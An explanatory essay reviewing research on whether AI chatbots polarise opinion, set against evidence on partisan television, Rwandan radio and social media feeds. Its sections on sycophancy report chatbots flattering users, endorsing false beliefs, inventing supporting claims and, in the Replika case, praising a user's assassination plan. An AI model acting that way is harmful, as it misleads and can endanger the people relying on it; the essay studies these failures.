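# Whether generative AI chatbots polarise opinion and erode shared truth

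## Polarisation, shared facts and the record of earlier media

Generative AI chatbots are programs that converse in ordinary language, writing a new answer to each message. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are the best known. Each runs on a large language model, a statistical model trained on an enormous quantity of text. Content generators use similar models to make text, images, audio or video for publication. Many people now ask chatbots questions about elections, wars, vaccines and taxes that they used to take to a newspaper, a search engine or a friend. The answers could in principle change what the public believes and how its members regard one another.

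Researchers disagree about how chatbots would affect public opinion. Some expect them to flatter each user's opinions and so drive people apart, while others expect them to pull people towards the same facts. Others expect little effect, and some worry that if everyone gets the same answers, those answers may be narrow or wrong.

People were suspicious of new media long before chatbots. *Scrolling politics*, a report by the British social research organisation NatCen, notes that critics accused newspapers of encouraging vigilantes, radio of spreading propaganda and television of eroding social and political trust. But González-Bailón (2026), in *The Hardest Part Is Always People*, points out that the telegraph let national and local newspapers build a shared public understanding of events as they unfolded. Social scientists have since tested several of these accusations, and their results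 vary considerably by medium and by what they measured.

### Four measures that can come apart

Issue polarisation is a widening distance between groups' positions on policy questions, such as how much to tax or how many migrants to admit. Affective polarisation is dislike and distrust of people on the other political side, regardless of how far apart the sides are on policy. Survey researchers often measure it with a "feeling thermometer". Respondents rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), and the researchers subtract the other party's rating from that of the respondent's own party. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) regard disagreement as a basic feature of democracy and hostility between the sides as the danger. They acknowledge that scholars dispute whether this hostility leads to political violence or to support for undemocratic behaviour.

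Attitude extremity is how far one person's opinion lies from the midpoint of a scale. Fragmentation of shared facts means that groups differ in what they believe to be true, and not only in their values.

Suppose two invented parties, the Greens and the Blues, answer a question about a carbon tax on a scale from 0 (no tax) to 10 (a very high tax).

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Greens' average position on the tax | 6 | 8 |
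| Blues' average position on the tax | 4 | 2 |
| Distance on policy | 2 | 6 |
| Average warmth towards own party | 80 | 75 |
| Average warmth towards the other party | 30 | 45 |
| Gap in warmth | 50 | 30 |

The distance on policy has tripled, while the gap in warmth has shrunk from 50 degrees to 30. Issue polarisation has therefore risen and affective polarisation has fallen, so a newspaper could truthfully report either a rise or a fall in polarisation.

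Opinions can also become more extreme without the parties moving further apart. In the "before" column, every Green is at 6 and every Blue is at 4. If half the Greens move to 10 and half to 2, while half the Blues move to 8 and half to 0, the party averages are still 6 and 4, but the average person's distance from the midpoint rises from 1 point to 4. None of these figures shows whether Greens and Blues agree on how much carbon the country emitted last year. If they agree, they are arguing about costs and values, but if they don't, their shared facts have fragmented. That can happen with a policy gap of any size.

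An echo chamber is an information setting in which a person meets mostly views that match her own. It is a suspected cause of all this rather than a fifth measure.

### How a chatbot differs from a broadcast and a feed

People can choose among channels, but a broadcaster sends the same message to everyone who tunes in.

A social media platform's ranking algorithm selects posts for each user from those other people have written, largely by predicting which will draw clicks, likes, comments and viewing time. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) compared the first 100 posts that each of several hundred users of X, formerly Twitter, would see with the algorithm and without it. Posts in the algorithmic feed had about 13,200 likes on average, against 2,800 in the chronological feed. The algorithmic feed showed posts from news organisations 58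 percent less often and posts from political activists 27 percent more often.

A chatbot writes its answer when the user asks and can fit it to everything the user has typed so far. Unlike a social media feed, it doesn't depend on someone having already written a post the user will find congenial. Two people with opposite politics may ask the same question and get different replies, and neither will see the other's. But a chatbot is more like a broadcaster than a feed in one respect, because a single company has trained the model behind millions of conversations. Any slant or caution introduced in training can appear in all of them.

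That training happens in stages. The company starts with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, and a vast collection of text. Software shows the network a passage, has it predict the next word or piece of a word, and adjusts the numbers to make the right continuation slightly more probable. After enough repetitions the network can continue almost any text in almost any voice, including text that is false or hateful. The company then trains it on examples of questions with good answers, so that it replies as an assistant would. Preference training then adjusts the model towards answers that human raters or users prefer. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes two or more answers to a question, people mark the one they like best, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the company tunes the chatbot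 to score well on those predictions. The chatbot's answers therefore come to reflect the raters' tastes. Raters like clear and accurate answers, but they may also like being told they are right. Many researchers trace sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with its user at the expense of accuracy, partly to this step.

Chatbot answers are also harder to study because they are private and made to order. Anyone can record a broadcast, and a browser extension can capture a feed. For chatbots, many researchers put controlled questions to the model themselves and score the answers. Such audits measure the content of the answers but not their effect on people.

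### Partisan television

Some of the firmest evidence that a news medium can change politics concerns the Fox News Channel, the conservative cable channel that Rupert Murdoch launched in the United States in October 1996. Cable companies in neighbouring towns added the channel in different years, for reasons that had little to do with local opinion, and by 2000 it was available in about a fifth of towns. *The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) used this as a natural experiment, in which circumstances assign a treatment almost at random. Comparing viewers with non-viewers would have proved little, because conservatives choose conservative television. Across 9,256 towns, the Republican share of the presidential vote between 1996 and 2000 rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns that had Fox News than in those that did not. The two groups of towns had shown no such difference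 in earlier elections, before the channel existed.

A small effect on a whole town's vote can imply strong persuasion among viewers, because most people in the town never watched. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated that Fox News persuaded between 3 and 28 percent of its non-Republican viewers to vote Republican. The range is wide because the estimate depends on whether a viewer is defined as someone who recalls watching in the past week or someone who watched for a full half-hour.

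*Bias in Cable News* (Martin and Yurukoglu, 2017) found that nearly 40 percent of the places in the comparison group already had Fox News by 2000, and better data lowered the estimated effect to between 0.26 and 0.36 points. The paper's own method relied on channel positions, which cable firms had assigned rather haphazardly as they expanded in the 1990s. A channel draws more viewers at position 25 than at position 65. Among people whom a better position led to watch Fox News for an extra 2.5 minutes a week, the Republican vote share rose by 0.3 points. For MSNBC, a rival that moved to the left from about 2006, the same method gave an imprecise estimate near zero. In the paper's model of viewers and voters, taking Fox News off cable would have reduced the Republican vote share by 0.46 points in 2000 and 6.34 points in 2008. The 2008 figure deserves more caution because it depends on the model's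 assumptions, and by then towns with and without the channel could no longer be compared. *From viewers to voters* (Ash, Galletta and colleagues, 2024) extended the channel-position method to 2020 and found that Fox News had moved Americans' ideology and party identity to the right, as well as their votes.

All of that is persuasion in one direction, which is different from polarisation. A conservative channel that persuades liberals brings the two sides closer together. It pushes them apart if its viewers are mostly conservatives who become more conservative and then want more of the same, while liberals do likewise with a liberal channel. Martin and Yurukoglu modelled this loop and found that cable news could account for a rise in ideological polarisation about as large as the one surveys recorded among the American public over a decade, though they call the rise "fairly small" in absolute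 terms. The rise in their model also depends on viewers preferring like-minded news. Without that preference, slanted channels in the model persuade people but do not sort them into camps.

### Radio and the Rwandan genocide

The most serious accusation against any medium is that radio helped cause the Rwandan genocide. In 1994 the perpetrators killed an estimated 800,000 to 1 million people while a popular station, Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), called for the extermination of the Tutsi minority. An international tribunal found two radio journalists guilty of inciting genocide. According to Straus's *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, the case became the textbook example of hate speech causing mass violence.

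Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, attributed about 51,000 perpetrators to the station, roughly 10 percent of the overall violence. He compared radio coverage with village records of prosecutions. Blattman (2010), in *Don't believe in propaganda?*, explained when an early draft appeared that Rwanda's hills put some villages in the line of sight of the two national transmitters and hid others, so reception varied for reasons unconnected with local hatred. Yanagizawa-Drott also found that the station caused more militia violence indirectly, by raising participation in villages next to those with reception, than directly in the villages that could hear it.

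Other scholars doubt even the 10 percent. One objection is that the method measures where people could have received the station but cannot show who listened. Danning makes this objection in a journal article that he summarised in *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that ‘hate speech’ causes violence*, published by FIRE, an American free-speech organisation. Straus argues that the broadcasts mattered only within a wider context of violence. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and violence in the Rwandan genocide II* finds this plausible and notes that the hill comparison cannot refute it, because the comparison measures only what reception added in a country where the other causes were already present. On any of these readings, most of the killing would have happened without the radio. But if the estimate is roughly right, the station helped to recruit tens of thousands of killers.

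### Feeds on Facebook, Instagram and X

Social media lets researchers change what randomly chosen people see without changing what everyone else sees, which was never possible with television. Academics working with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, did this on a large scale during the 2020 US election.

In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) found that the median American user got 50.4 percent of what they saw on Facebook from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics, and 14.7 percent from the other side. About one user in five got more than three-quarters from like-minded sources. Political content made up around 7 percent of what the median user saw. The team then cut like-minded content by about a third for three months for a randomly chosen portion of 23,377 consenting users. Those users saw less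 uncivil language and somewhat more content from the other side, but the change had no detectable effect on eight measures of attitude, including affective polarisation, ideological extremity and belief in false claims.

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, switched Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to a chronological one. The users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and more untrustworthy content. After three months, neither issue nor affective polarisation had changed significantly.

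An experiment by Gauthier and colleagues gives a reason to hesitate before clearing feed algorithms of blame, as many people do on the basis of these results. In the summer of 2023 they paid 4,965 American X users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. People who switched from the algorithm to the chronological feed did not change, just as on Facebook. But those who switched to the algorithm moved to the right on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. For example, they were more likely to rank inflation, immigration and crime as priorities, and less likely to think well of Ukraine's president. They had also begun to follow conservative activists. Long-standing users of the algorithm may already have been following such accounts, and would continue to do so after it was turned off. An experiment that turns off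 an algorithm after years of use can therefore miss the effect it had at the start. The two groups had originally chosen different feeds, however, so an unmeasured difference in temperament could explain part of the contrast. Neither switch changed how people felt about the other party.

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) tested whether hostile political posts affect how people feel about the other party. They had 1,256 X users install a browser extension during the 2024 presidential campaign. As the feed loaded, a language model flagged political posts that expressed partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes, which made up about a tenth of the posts these users saw. The extension moved flagged posts far down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others. The experiment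 lasted ten days, including three days of baseline measurement. An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), reports that participants who saw fewer such posts ended 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and participants who saw more ended 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates only just pass the usual threshold for statistical significance, but they are more believable because they are similar in size and opposite in direction.

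Stray and colleagues ran the longest of these tests, with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the same election. They compared the platforms' own ranking with five alternatives, such as promoting posts that showed compassion and reasoning, or adding news from a balanced list of outlets. Taken together, the alternatives lowered an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap in warmth by 1.5 degrees. That gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States for four decades, so the reduction equals roughly two and a half years of growth. Support for partisan violence, empathy across party lines and knowledge of the news did not change, and users reported slightly worse experiences. With ten outcomes under test, one small positive result could be due to chance, although the effect was in the same direction for all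 five alternatives. The browser extension used in the test did not work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, so the study probably underestimated the effect.

The studies contradict each other less than their headlines do. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. Gauthier and colleagues found an effect of that size, on different questions, and Stray and colleagues found one less than a quarter as large. A null result on Facebook in 2020 is compatible with a small effect of either kind. Policy opinions and hostility also changed separately, as they did for the Greens and Blues. X's own algorithm changed opinions on policy but not hostility, while feeds that researchers had redesigned did change hostility.

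Surveys give little support to the idea that social media turns large numbers of people into extremists. In Britain, NatCen found that 26 percent of people who get their political news mainly from social media hold strongly left-wing or right-wing views, compared with 32 percent of those who rely on other media. The social media group is much younger and less interested in politics, so the comparison does not rule out a polarising effect.

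### Television and fear

George Gerbner, a communication scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, developed a theory of how media could make people afraid. From the late 1960s, his team counted the violent acts in American television drama, where violence was far more common than in real life. He argued that television "cultivates" a picture of the world over years of viewing, so that heavy viewers come to believe the world is as dangerous as it looks on screen. His surveys asked, for instance, about the chance of being involved in violence in a given week. Heavy viewers were more likely than light viewers to give the higher answer, which was closer to what television showed, and they trusted other people less. Gerbner called this the mean world syndrome.

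The correlation between television viewing and fear proved hard to interpret. In 1979 Anthony Doob and Glenn Macdonald surveyed high-crime and low-crime neighbourhoods in and around Toronto. People in dangerous areas watched more television and were more afraid, but most of the link between viewing and fear disappeared after allowing for neighbourhood. Paul Hirsch reanalysed Gerbner's American data the following year, allowing for several background characteristics together, and found little correlation left. He also found that people who watched no television were more fearful than light viewers, which Gerbner's theory did not predict. Gerbner's group replied that viewing affects some groups more than others, and that heavy viewing draws people of different backgrounds towards one "mainstream" outlook. Later reviews pooling several decades of studies put the average correlation between viewing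 and television-like beliefs at around 0.1. A correlation of that size means viewing accounts for about 1 percent of the variation in those beliefs, and part of that may arise because anxious people stay at home and watch more television.

Experiments on feeds offer better evidence about cause, but only for anger and sadness, not fear. In the study by Piccardi and colleagues, users who saw fewer hostile posts reported about 5 points less anger on a 100-point scale while scrolling. The difference had disappeared by the survey after the experiment.

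### What an average can hide

Commentators blamed most of these media long before anyone had a credible comparison group. They treated echo chambers on Facebook and the power of Rwandan radio as settled facts, but later comparisons found smaller effects than they had assumed, or none. That is a reason to check what comparison supports any claim about chatbots.

A small average effect can still mean serious harm. If ratings on the warmth measure have a standard deviation of 25 degrees, an experiment that can rule out only effects above 0.12 standard deviations will miss an average shift of under 3 degrees. If one user in twenty became 40 degrees more hostile and nobody else changed, the average would move by 2 degrees, and the experiment would not detect it. Nyhan and colleagues looked for differences by ideology, political knowledge and earlier exposure and found none, but such broad groups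 could still conceal a few badly affected people. The stakes also depend on where the effect falls. DellaVigna and Kaplan put the national effect of Fox News in 2000 at 0.15 to 0.2 percentage points, or some 200,000 votes. Even if the corrected data halve that number, a small fraction of it would exceed the 537-vote margin in Florida that decided the presidency that year.

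## The case that agreeable chatbots drive people apart

A chatbot that agrees with every user will tell people on opposite sides of a question that they are right. If they believe it, they will end up further apart and more certain than before. This argument depends on four assumptions. Training must reward agreement, whichever side the user is on. People must like an agreeable chatbot enough to keep using it. They must take its agreement as evidence that they are right, rather than as politeness. And they must hear too little from other sources to undo the effect.

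Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, asked 249 social and computer scientists how AI advice would affect people leaning opposite ways on a range of decisions, and 82.3 percent predicted that it would drive them further apart. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda for chatbots, gives the usual reason, which is that chatbots learn in training to validate their users, and this "can cause echo chamber effects and belief entrenchment". The US senator Amy Klobuchar made a similar complaint at a congressional hearing in October 2025, saying that chatbots "are frequently designed to tell users what they want to hear", as Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) report in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*.

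### How training can reward agreement

A chatbot is not at fault for agreeing with a user who is right, and researchers have looked for sycophancy in different behaviours. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists accepting false claims, endorsing the user's conduct in a quarrel, supporting their existing political views and failing to question how they frame a problem.

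Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested. When users objected to an answer and asked "Are you sure?", one early version of Claude wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions. To look for a cause, the team analysed 15,000 pairs of answers that human raters had compared. Matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer a rater preferred. But no single feature changed the probability that an answer was preferred by more than about 6 percent, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

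Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that training can magnify a small preference. An idealised version of preference training multiplies the probability of each possible answer by e^(βr), then rescales the results so they add up to one. Here r is the answer's score from a model of raters' tastes, and β measures how hard the company pushes for high scores. Suppose a model endorses a user's false belief in 20 percent of its answers before training, and those answers all score one point more than answers that correct her. The share of endorsing answers rises to 40 percent at β = 1 and 83 percent at β = 3. If the correcting answers score one point more instead, the share falls to 8 percent at β = 1.

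Shapira and colleagues tested public scoring models on factual questions and found that agreeing with the user's mistake earned a higher average score than correcting it for 30 to 40 percent of questions. For the majority, training would push chatbots towards correcting the user. Where a bias towards agreement exists, raters can favour agreeing with a user who supports a policy and also with one who opposes it, so a company can't remove the bias by balancing its training data between the two sides.

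In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that it believed this and other changes had weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. A few expert testers had thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, partly because the users who tried it liked it.

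That episode also supports the claim that people like agreeable chatbots. So do the experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), in which participants trusted a sycophantic model more. But people may like agreeableness only up to a point. When Conlon and Schwardmann instructed a chatbot to be more sycophantic than usual, participants found it less useful and less enjoyable.

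The newest evidence that raters prefer agreeable answers is weaker than is usually suggested. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three large collections of human ratings. In one, raters preferred the more agreeable of two answers 35.5 percent of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9 percent. In another, with raters from five countries, the gap was only 1.5 points. Raters often favoured agreement most when the user was right, but the exceptions depended on who did the rating. On false claims about morals and relationships, visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on answers, favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while the five-country raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

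Chatbots may also learn to flatter from language models, which companies use alongside human raters to grade answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write grading rules for values such as empathy and social harmony. Its rules for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The team then trained a small model on 20 sets of such rules, chosen because they seemed likely to encourage flattery. This produced unwarranted agreement in 39.9 percent of tests, compared with 36.9 percent under rules that rewarded the opposite values.

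Information about the user had a larger effect. When the team put a one-paragraph profile of an invented user before messages written to tempt a chatbot into agreeing, unwarranted agreement rose in all 14 models tested, by an average of 7 percentage points. This matters for chatbots that remember their users' opinions. However, without a profile, the rate of unwarranted agreement ranged from 0.18 percent in one model to 47.88 percent in another, so a user's choice of chatbot could matter much more than the profile.

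### What a "yes" is worth

How far agreement should move someone depends on what she thinks produced it. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is easiest to use with odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is its probability if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose an honest adviser says "you're right" 75 percent of the time when you are right and 25 percent of the time when you are wrong. Her agreement has a likelihood ratio of 3 to 1 in your favour.

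Two invented users, Ana and Ben, disagree about whether a new speed limit has reduced accidents in their city. Ana puts the probability that it has at 0.6, and Ben puts it at 0.4. Each tells a chatbot what they think, and it agrees with each of them three times. Both treat every reply as if it came from the honest adviser.

Ana's odds on the claim start at 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and triple with each of the three replies to reach 40.5, a probability of 0.98. Ben's odds start at 0.67, and each reply divides them by three because the chatbot agrees with him that the claim is false, so he ends at a probability of 0.02. If the same chatbot had told both of them three times that the limit worked, Ana would still have reached 0.98, but Ben would have reached 0.95.

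Now suppose both people know that the chatbot always agrees. It would say "yes" whether they were right or wrong, so its answer has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change either person's confidence.

Partial awareness has an effect in between. Suppose a user thinks a random half of the replies are automatic agreement and the other half are honest. For her, the probability of a "yes" is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.875 if she is right, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625 if she is wrong. The ratio of these probabilities falls to 1.4, so three "yes" replies multiply the odds she gives to being right by 2.74.

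| What the users believe about the chatbot | Likelihood ratio of each "yes" | Ana ends at | Ben ends at |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is always honest | 3 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Half its replies are automatic agreement | 1.4 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| It always agrees | 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Ana and Ben are better protected if they instead think there is an even chance that this chatbot flatters *all* the time. Three agreements in a row then multiply Ana's odds by only 1.4 in total, because an unbroken run of agreement also suggests a flatterer. She ends at 0.68 and Ben at 0.32.

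The calculations also count the three replies as separate pieces of evidence. If the chatbot is just repeating itself, the replies should count as one piece of evidence, even if the chatbot is honest.

### Confirming a wrong rule

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) applies the same reasoning to a chatbot that supplies examples. A user forms a hypothesis from some initial evidence and tells the chatbot. A sycophantic chatbot then chooses an example that fits her hypothesis, whereas an unbiased one would draw it from the world as it is. If she assumes the example is a fair sample, she grows more confident without learning anything.

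Batista and Griffiths prove that the average belief across many such users stays at the level set by the first evidence, even as each user becomes more certain. Suppose that evidence makes a claim 60 percent probable, and 100 users adopt "true" or "false" in that proportion. About 60 will become almost sure that the claim is true, and about 40 almost sure that it is false. This happens even if users have no bias towards their own opinions, as long as they believe the chatbot's examples are a fair sample and have no better source.

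To test the idea, Batista and Griffiths recruited 557 people for a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind them. The rule was that all three must be even, but a natural guess is narrower, such as "numbers that go up by two". In each of three rounds, participants told a chatbot their guess and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Between rounds, the chatbot showed them a new sequence. All five groups used GPT-5.1, with different instructions for each group.

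| What the chatbot did | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Showed even numbers from a fixed random list | 29.5% |
| Showed even numbers that broke the user's guess | 14.1% |
| Praised the user's thinking | 11.8% |
| Showed even numbers that fitted the user's guess | 8.4% |
| Ran the game with no special instructions | 5.9% |

People who saw the random list found the rule five times as often as those who used the ordinary chatbot, but that comparison was exploratory. In the planned comparison between sequences that fitted a guess and sequences that broke it, the difference in how often people found the rule was not statistically significant. Confidence differed much more clearly. It rose by 5 points with the ordinary chatbot and by 9.5 with confirming sequences, but fell by 21 with disconfirming sequences and by 57 with the random list.

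The group that received praise did no worse than the group with the ordinary chatbot, so the choice of examples seems to have done more harm than a flattering tone. It is less clear how far this applies to politics. Participants had no stake in the rule about even numbers, and none of them tried the puzzle without a chatbot. The random list also came from people who already knew the answer, and no such list exists for a question like whether immigration lowers wages.

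### A spiral without bad reasoning

Chandra and colleagues ask whether a user who reasons perfectly could still be misled. In their model, she starts out believing there is a 0.5 probability that vaccines are safe. In each round she states an opinion, picking each side with a probability equal to her belief in it. The chatbot has two pieces of news, each with a 60 percent chance of pointing towards the truth. When it replies impartially, it reports one of them at random. When it replies sycophantically, it tells her whichever claim best supports the opinion she just stated, even if it has to make the claim up. She assumes the chatbot is impartial and updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

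Each piece of news has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 to 1, but the conversation lasts 100 rounds. If the user happens to lean one way early on, she is more likely to voice that opinion again and so receive more support for it.

The team simulated 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy. Each user began by giving the falsehood a 50 percent chance of being true, and the team counted how often the user became at least 99 percent sure of it. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. When every reply was sycophantic, it happened half the time, while the other half of users, by chance, became just as sure of the truth. Even one sycophantic reply in ten raised the rate detectably. Barring the chatbot from inventing anything lowered the rate but did not solve the problem, because the chatbot could still choose which true facts to report.

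They then gave the user a full understanding of how the chatbot picks its replies, but left her to work out how often it flatters. False certainty became much rarer. Its rate was still higher than with an impartial chatbot when 10 to 50 percent of replies were sycophantic, but fell when flattery was more frequent and so easier to detect. Similarly, constant agreement did not persuade Ana and Ben, but occasional honesty made the chatbot's agreement persuasive. The user found it harder to detect flattery that used only true facts, and false certainty then stayed above the impartial level whenever at least 20 percent of replies were sycophantic.

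These results depend on a user who discusses one yes-or-no question for 100 rounds and learns nothing about it elsewhere. Chandra and colleagues chose their numbers arbitrarily, though they report that the pattern holds for other values. A user who starts out fairly confident of the truth is led astray less often. The model shows that users don't have to be foolish to become certain of something false, but it can't predict how many real users will.

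### Believing things together with a chatbot

In both formal models, the chatbot supplies evidence and the user does the thinking. In *Hallucinating with AI* (2025), Osler, a philosopher at the University of Exeter, argues that the two are harder to separate, and that people can also come to hallucinate *with* a chatbot, holding beliefs that neither had worked out alone. People usually describe a chatbot's errors as something it does *to* its users, like a newspaper printing a false report.

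She starts from the theory of distributed cognition, which holds that thinking often takes place through objects and other people as well as the brain. In a well-known example, a man with Alzheimer's disease writes addresses in a notebook that he always carries, and the notebook serves as his memory. A chatbot that is always at hand, remembers past conversations and has its user's trust can play a similar role. Any error it introduces then becomes part of how the user remembers.

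People check their sense of what is real against other people, by asking whether they heard the noise too or whether a colleague was really being rude. Unlike a notebook, a chatbot replies, so it can seem to provide that check while taking the user's own account as its starting point.

Osler's main case is Jaswant Singh Chail, who entered the grounds of Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021 with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had spent weeks discussing the plan with "Sarai", a companion on the chatbot app Replika. When he said he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed, and it called his plan wise. The chatbot affirmed Chail's own delusion and helped him develop it. Osler thinks the same could happen with political beliefs. Someone convinced that an election was stolen could use a chatbot to work out how the fraud was done, who did it and what to do about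 it, without having to find other believers.

Chail was suffering from psychosis, and nobody can know what he would have done without the app. Osler herself calls it speculative to suggest that the chatbot helped turn his delusion into action. Psychiatrists' work on the question is also at an early stage. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, propose that mirroring, personalisation and sycophancy combine in an "amplification spiral", but they offer the idea as a guide to research.

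Private delusions would also not necessarily polarise people. If a million users each came to believe in a different personal revelation, they would agree on fewer facts, but they would not split into opposing camps. Osler's argument bears on polarisation mainly where the original suspicion is already partisan, such as the suspicion that the election was stolen.

### Whether users see through flattery

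People have long experience of flatterers, so they may discount what a flattering chatbot tells them. Conlon and Schwardmann model this formally. If users know how much a chatbot flatters, they can subtract the flattery and keep whatever information remains. Someone who expects warm approval, for example, will read faint praise as criticism. Flattery then distorts decisions only when it exceeds what users expect.

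Their experiment fits this account. They gave 1,500 participants ten decisions each from a set of 30, including how to invest, how much to give a stranger and whether to support a policy. Participants said which way they leaned, then either talked to a chatbot or did not, and then decided. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, raising 63 percent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet it brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. A more sycophantic version reduced this convergence but did not drive people further apart than having no chatbot. Even a slanted reply usually contained something the user had not considered. An initial leaning on an investment is a much weaker commitment than party loyalty, but most of the experts who predicted divergence predicted it for these same tasks.

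Other sources can also undo the effect. Suppose the speed limit really did reduce accidents, and Ben reads three honest reports saying so, each as strong as he takes the chatbot's replies to be. The three reports cancel the effect of the flattery, leaving his probability that the limit worked at 0.4, and a fourth raises it to 0.67. Neither Bayesian account of sycophancy includes such reports. The argument for divergence therefore depends heavily on people using the chatbot so often that it displaces what they would otherwise read and hear.

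Those who expect harm can reply that people may recognise flattery and still be influenced by it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some saw a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning lowered their trust in the chatbot, but it did not measurably reduce their belief that they were in the right or make them more willing to repair the relationship. The experiment could have missed a reduction of up to about 0.2 standard deviations in that belief. It also studied personal conflicts rather than politics, though Ibrahim and colleagues cite a similar finding for political discussions.

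Users also differ in what they do once they notice sycophancy. Some users in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) stopped conversing with chatbots and used them only for practical tasks, while one wrote that "out of loneliness, you begin accepting it". Users may learn more from practice than from a banner, since people who used AI at least weekly converged more in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment. But practice doesn't protect everyone. Chandra and colleagues describe Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe after weeks of talking to a chatbot. He kept believing the chatbot even after he began to suspect it was flattering him.

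## The case that chatbots draw people towards common facts

A chatbot can also contradict its users, and if it contradicts all of them in the same way, it may bring their views closer together. The journalist Dylan Matthews, in *Pro-social media*, begins his version of this argument with a dispute on X. On 7 January 2026 an agent of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, shot and killed Renee Good as she drove her car in Minneapolis. Video of the shooting appeared the same day. Paul Graham, an investor who criticises Donald Trump but has many admirers on the technology industry's political right, posted about the killing, and some of those admirers turned on him. In the replies, one user asked Grok, X's chatbot, whether Good had been trying to run the agent over, and another asked whether the agent was right to use lethal force. Grok answered no to both questions.

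Elon Musk controls both X and Grok, and many of the conservatives he had drawn to the thread disliked these answers. According to Matthews, the Claude, GPT and Gemini models of the time gave similar ones, with perhaps a few more caveats. Matthews thinks models trained on similar text are unlikely to give conflicting answers about something as basic as what a picture shows. They will also often keep giving the same answer to people who dislike it.

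The thread is evidence only about how chatbots answer. Matthews doesn't report that anyone changed their mind, and he grants that asking Grok is not the same as deferring to it. The question about lethal force also depends on law and values, so chatbots that give the same answer to it agree on more than facts.

### Converging and diverging media

Matthews classifies communication technologies by how they affect a population's sense of reality. A diverging medium gives people more accounts of the world, and more varied ones, so their beliefs drift apart. A converging medium has the opposite effect because it gives them fewer and more similar accounts.

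Matthews's historical example of divergence is the printing press in sixteenth-century Europe. It let the Lutherans spread their ideas in bulk, which earlier heretics such as the Lollards could not do. Matthews also cites a less obvious effect, described by the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein. When scribes had to copy every book by hand, they struggled even to preserve what Europe already knew. Printing let readers compare texts that no twelfth-century monk could have seen together, and notice where they contradicted each other. The Catholic Church could eventually print as much as the Lutherans did, but it could not remove the contradictions. Matthews's modern example is social media, where each user's feed may contradict their own family's feeds.

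Matthews's example of convergence is American television news from the 1950s to the 1990s, when three networks (NBC, ABC and CBS) dominated. In the mid-1960s, 90 percent of the televisions in use at dinner time showed one of their newscasts. With only two rivals, each network gained little by being different, whereas a channel with dozens of rivals gains more. They came to rely on the same officials and to air the same narrow range of opinion. Vox's *AI could reverse social media’s worst consequence* (2026) adds that each network wanted the largest possible audience, which discouraged unusual views. Matthews doesn't claim that the shared picture was fair. In 1961 the head of CBS fired the correspondent Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, activists who rode buses through the South to challenge segregation.

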